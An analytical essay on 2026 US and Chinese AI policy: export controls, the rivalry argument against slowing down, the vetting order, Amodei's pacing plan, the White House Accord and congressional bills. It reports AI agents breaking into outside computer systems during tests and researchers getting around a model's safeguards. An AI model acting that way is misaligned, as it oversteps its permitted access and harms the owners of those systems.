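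Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy people who argue this way. In Washington she met several who wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She thinks fear makes people overrate whatever China is good at. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but its industry uses almost two thirds of it, and spare power is little help to a company without chips. A person who cannot name a sufficient lead is not really arguing about timing, because the same reasoning would rule out a slowdown with a lead of six months, two years or ten.

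### Buying time with export controls

The United States can also lengthen its lead by keeping chips out of China. It first restricted sales of advanced AI chips there in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

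Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Smugglers have put invented brand names on Nvidia chips, and many firms rent chips abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases each holding 15 hard drives, to train a model on servers they had rented there. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot relies heavily on these centres and expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses them completely, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, partly because of the defences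 against distillation. It is too early to measure the rule's effect, since these accounts come from anonymous insiders speaking within weeks of its start, and some operators can continue without permission until February 2027.

Chip policy affects the lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much if it sold China its advanced chips freely. If those ratios lasted, the formula would give leads of 16, 11 and three months before any distillation. Yet Sacks, who said that every month counts, pushed to loosen the restrictions on chip sales.

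He reasoned that Chinese developers who use American chips stay dependent on American technology and have less reason to build their own. Alexander replies that China would buy the chips and develop its own anyway. Events in 2026 support Alexander. In January the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers.

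Still, the controls give China's chip industry more customers. Zhang Yi, who runs a technology research firm in China, told AFP that the new restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). That hardware has a long way to go, as only about 16% of the AI chips made in 2026 by Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, used Chinese memory.

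Critics also say that export controls intensify the race by convincing Beijing that Washington means to hold China down. Talk of winning already has a similar effect. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Controls may also make those arguments harder, and they leave China with less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together. But Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, expect a longer lead to give the United States more influence in negotiations and more time to manage the risks.

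Restricting China's access to chips would give the United States time, and much depends on how it uses that time. If it keeps developing AI at full speed, Chinese leaders can reasonably conclude that it wants to dominate them. Its claim to be worried about safety is easier to believe if it slows down too, although China would still bear more of the burden.

A government that means to slow down at some point would risk less by doing so in the next few years than by waiting until China can make its own chips. Epoch AI's Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about the period after that. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s.

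## What happened in 2026 when safety warnings met these motives?

The Trump administration refused to slow AI development in 2026, usually citing competition with China. But it accepted safety measures that barely slowed development, and in June it forced two of the most capable American models offline, so it did not treat every delay as losing to China.

### The vetting order

The year's first big dispute in Washington followed the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company kept from general release because hackers could have used it to attack power grids and other vital systems. Officials drafted an executive order that would have created a voluntary scheme for companies to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the scheme.

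Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, when executives were already on their way to the ceremony. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that he had taken calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence, and that a later administration would make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

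The rivalry argument had stopped a voluntary scheme, though probably not on its own. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, and a 90-day review could have delayed sales of those models. But in a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. The Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so its choice of questions may have raised these figures. However, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had asked for much the same thing in an open letter that week.

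On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change was a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability, and the Treasury runs a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software weaknesses. Like the draft, the order rules out any compulsory licence. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

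The lobbying therefore saved companies up to two months but did not end the vetting. A government that fears a rival has its own reasons to test models, because a model that can break into American power stations can also break into Chinese ones.

### Eighteen days offline

Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June.

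*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the decision to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the Commerce Department acted within about a day. It used export control law because the United States had no law on dangerous AI. It is unclear whether export control law applies, because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server.

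Officials would have had no obvious legal power to act on the safety problem without the concern, rooted in national rivalry, that foreigners might misuse American technology. Personal hostility may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and a senior Pentagon official had called Amodei "a liar". Rasser argues that even if the technical worry was sound, the government needed a proper process for checking it, and he wants Congress to create an agency to do so.

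The shutdown is hard to reconcile with the view that every month counts. The administration had just cut a voluntary review to protect the American lead, yet it then took two of the best American models away from their users for more than half a month. Withdrawing a finished model gives up less of the lead than halting research, but so does testing a model before its release.

### Amodei's plan

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down alone, because they thought each company and country was under intense pressure to keep going. That summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from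 Anthropic and publicly warned that companies were putting competition ahead of safety.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei writes that two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors. The second was his view that the attack by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and no better aligned with human intentions.

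He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. The models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, which makes extra time more valuable. This answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with a delay.

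His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that each side complies.

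Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Without them, no company could be sure that its competitors had slowed down. The second step needs the government's help because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.

Amodei accepts the rivalry argument's claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but denies that slowing down has to produce one. He wants the United States to refuse to sell China advanced chips, stop smugglers and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He also wants democracies to have a lead "as large as possible".

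Several of Amodei's competitors publicly agreed with him. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

Musk's support was narrower than it first sounded. He later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a new model's capabilities would protect people from its misuse, but its developer could still build a more powerful one. Musk had also helped stop the voluntary vetting order less than four months earlier.

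### Why Washington refused

Trump replied the next day. He said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He also argued that winning would help address the risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference, and called the executives' concerns "a hoax".

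Trump's refusal to slow down did not depend entirely on rivalry with China. If the danger is a hoax, there is no risk to weigh against a Chinese lead, and a president would have no reason to slow down even if China did not exist. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to distrust their motives, but it could just as well be a reason to think they were worried.

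House Speaker Mike Johnson took the danger more seriously. He accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" but opposed a moratorium, saying it would let China overtake the United States. He also warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and Johnson did not estimate how much a more modest law would reduce the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* later found that slowing down was more compatible with keeping the lead than many people thought.

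Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to slow development down, but neither he nor Johnson said how. The House went into recess on 17 September and was not due back until after the November elections. Even narrow AI bills had failed for years, so the rivalry argument probably gave Congress a respectable reason for inaction rather than causing it.

The growth argument was less prominent in these replies. Trump thinks light regulation boosts the economy, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* notes, and later that month he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expected to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. But growth may have been hard to sell before an election, whereas warnings about China did not require voters to expect any benefit from AI themselves. Voters in both parties were complaining about electricity bills, water supplies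 and farmland lost to data centres. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October, quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly.

### Why Beijing refused

China's government rejected a slowdown too, although it worries that people could use AI to threaten its political system and vital infrastructure. It updated its safety framework on 14 September to reduce those dangers. The Straits Times reports that these safeguards are not meant to slow companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had narrowed the gap with the best American models.

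Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto quotes the remark in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The charge fits only part of the proposal well. Amodei does want to deny China chips and keep it behind, but his limits on the pace of development would apply to American companies first. If those companies slowed down and China still got chips despite the controls, Chinese companies would gain ground.

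Trump was suspicious too, writing that China was the only party happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Each side therefore saw calls for restraint as helping the other, which is typical of a security dilemma. An American company that campaigns for chip controls was also unlikely to persuade Beijing that its proposal was sincere.

### Was the proposal self-serving?

Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to protect established companies from newer competitors. He also wrote that AI companies wanted to slow down because customers and victims could sue them after a damaging cyberattack. According to Alberto, others read the essay as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale.

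Each charge is plausible. Anthropic was one of the two leading companies, and if everyone slows down, the leaders keep their positions. It was also preparing to sell shares. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in its leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Telling the public that AI might soon be able to take over the internet also tells them that the technology is extremely powerful.

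But letting in outsiders who can report a company's failures is a real disadvantage, and Anthropic accepted it before any competitor had to. Sacks's point about lawsuits also partly supports the warning, since a company fears paying for a terrible cyberattack only if it thinks its models could cause one.

Sacks also made a simpler challenge, writing that executives who found their unreleased models frightening could slow down without anyone's permission. That is true, and it is a fair test of their sincerity. But as the models of AI races show, a company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

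Altman delayed OpenAI's public share sale until at least 2027, saying he wanted the company to be able to make confident decisions about safety. Public shareholders might press it to release products sooner. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time, so it still needed investors.

Some critics objected to what Amodei said about China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of promoting an AI Cold War, although Shultz thinks he is better on safety than his competitors. Bauschard writes that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. This criticism matters more than the question of motives, because if a Chinese lead would be less harmful than Amodei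 believes, the United States could safely slow down for longer than he proposes.

### A hotline without brakes

Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 24 September. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also adopted Trump's term "super intelligence", which he prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

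The two countries could reach this agreement despite their rivalry because neither had to slow down or reveal how its models worked. A hotline is useful even between governments that mean to keep racing. If AI agents attacked a Chinese bank from American servers, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons and went on building nuclear weapons.

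Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people thought it was two.

This estimate weakens his own case. If he is right, American companies could work at half speed for two years before China caught up, so the United States could slow down for the year or two that Amodei wants, even without China's cooperation. Most of the estimates based on released models put the lead closer to seven months, which would make a long slowdown riskier. Trump refused on the grounds that a country in front should not "open it up". That may be a good reason not to share technology, but two countries can agree to slow down without sharing any.

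Both leaders also had reasons for a friendly summit that had nothing to do with superintelligence. They extended a truce in their trade war by two months, and Trump wanted a steady supply of Chinese rare earths. Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" because China controls these supplies, and that American data centres also depend on Chinese parts. An agreement on AI incidents was an easy way to show progress. American and Chinese officials had already held their first talks on AI two years before.

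### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and to stop them from breaking into other systems.
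2. **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to make its own assessment.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations later.

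The third layer resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy it, and such an auditor sees much less than an evaluator who works inside the company. The Accord omits his second step, limits on the pace of progress. Six American companies could not promise his third, an agreement with China. Amodei called the document "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

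The people who had opposed the May draft had little reason to object to the Accord, which Musk and Zuckerberg both signed. It let companies choose their own auditors and did not require them to show the government a model before releasing it.

Rivalry and the hope of growth therefore still ruled out compulsory limits, but not safety measures that companies could run themselves. Public opinion helps explain why the White House wanted any agreement. The elections were five weeks away, and the summer's break-ins had made the danger much easier to believe. The companies also stood to gain, because a promise to regulate themselves might reassure nervous customers and persuade Congress not to regulate them.

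The day also showed that the pressure to compete had barely eased. OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, while the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Three days later, on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down joint safety work with Beijing, despite the progress at the summit.

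### From promises to laws

In November the Trump administration was willing to talk to China about dangerous models, but it was also trying to stop China from building better ones. Trump and Xi had agreed to meet again that month at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, and Bessent spoke of a dialogue that would cover the testing of advanced models, a more practical subject than "risks and benefits". The same month, the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies overseas.

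Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

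The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Rivalry is an obvious explanation for the two governments' absence but a weaker one for the companies'. Google and Meta had accepted more detailed promises at the White House six weeks earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which face the same Chinese competitors, signed both documents. The Call's wording would not have slowed anyone down much, and without the signatures of the two leading countries, it could not reassure either of them about the other.

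In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. He also wanted Congress to set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human control, and to create a legal basis for controlling the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and he listed other steps it had taken voluntarily.

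In the essay, Amodei again accepts both reasons for building AI. He writes that stopping or pausing is neither possible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to set an example that makes competitors more careful. The example is more powerful when the company is in front, but he admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. On 19 November, Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, which brought in new shareholders who will expect it to grow. The sale raised about $81 billion, the most of any company in history, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

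By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
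- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The rivalry argument is stronger against some of these proposals than others. Schiff's approval rule would mostly delay finished models, and a hold of a few months would reduce the real lead only slightly. Limits on the growth of capabilities would reduce it more, but they are the only one of the three measures that resembles pacing. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter, and a president who opposes a slowdown can use a veto to block any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

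Most of its measures would also take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, well after the date by which Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet.
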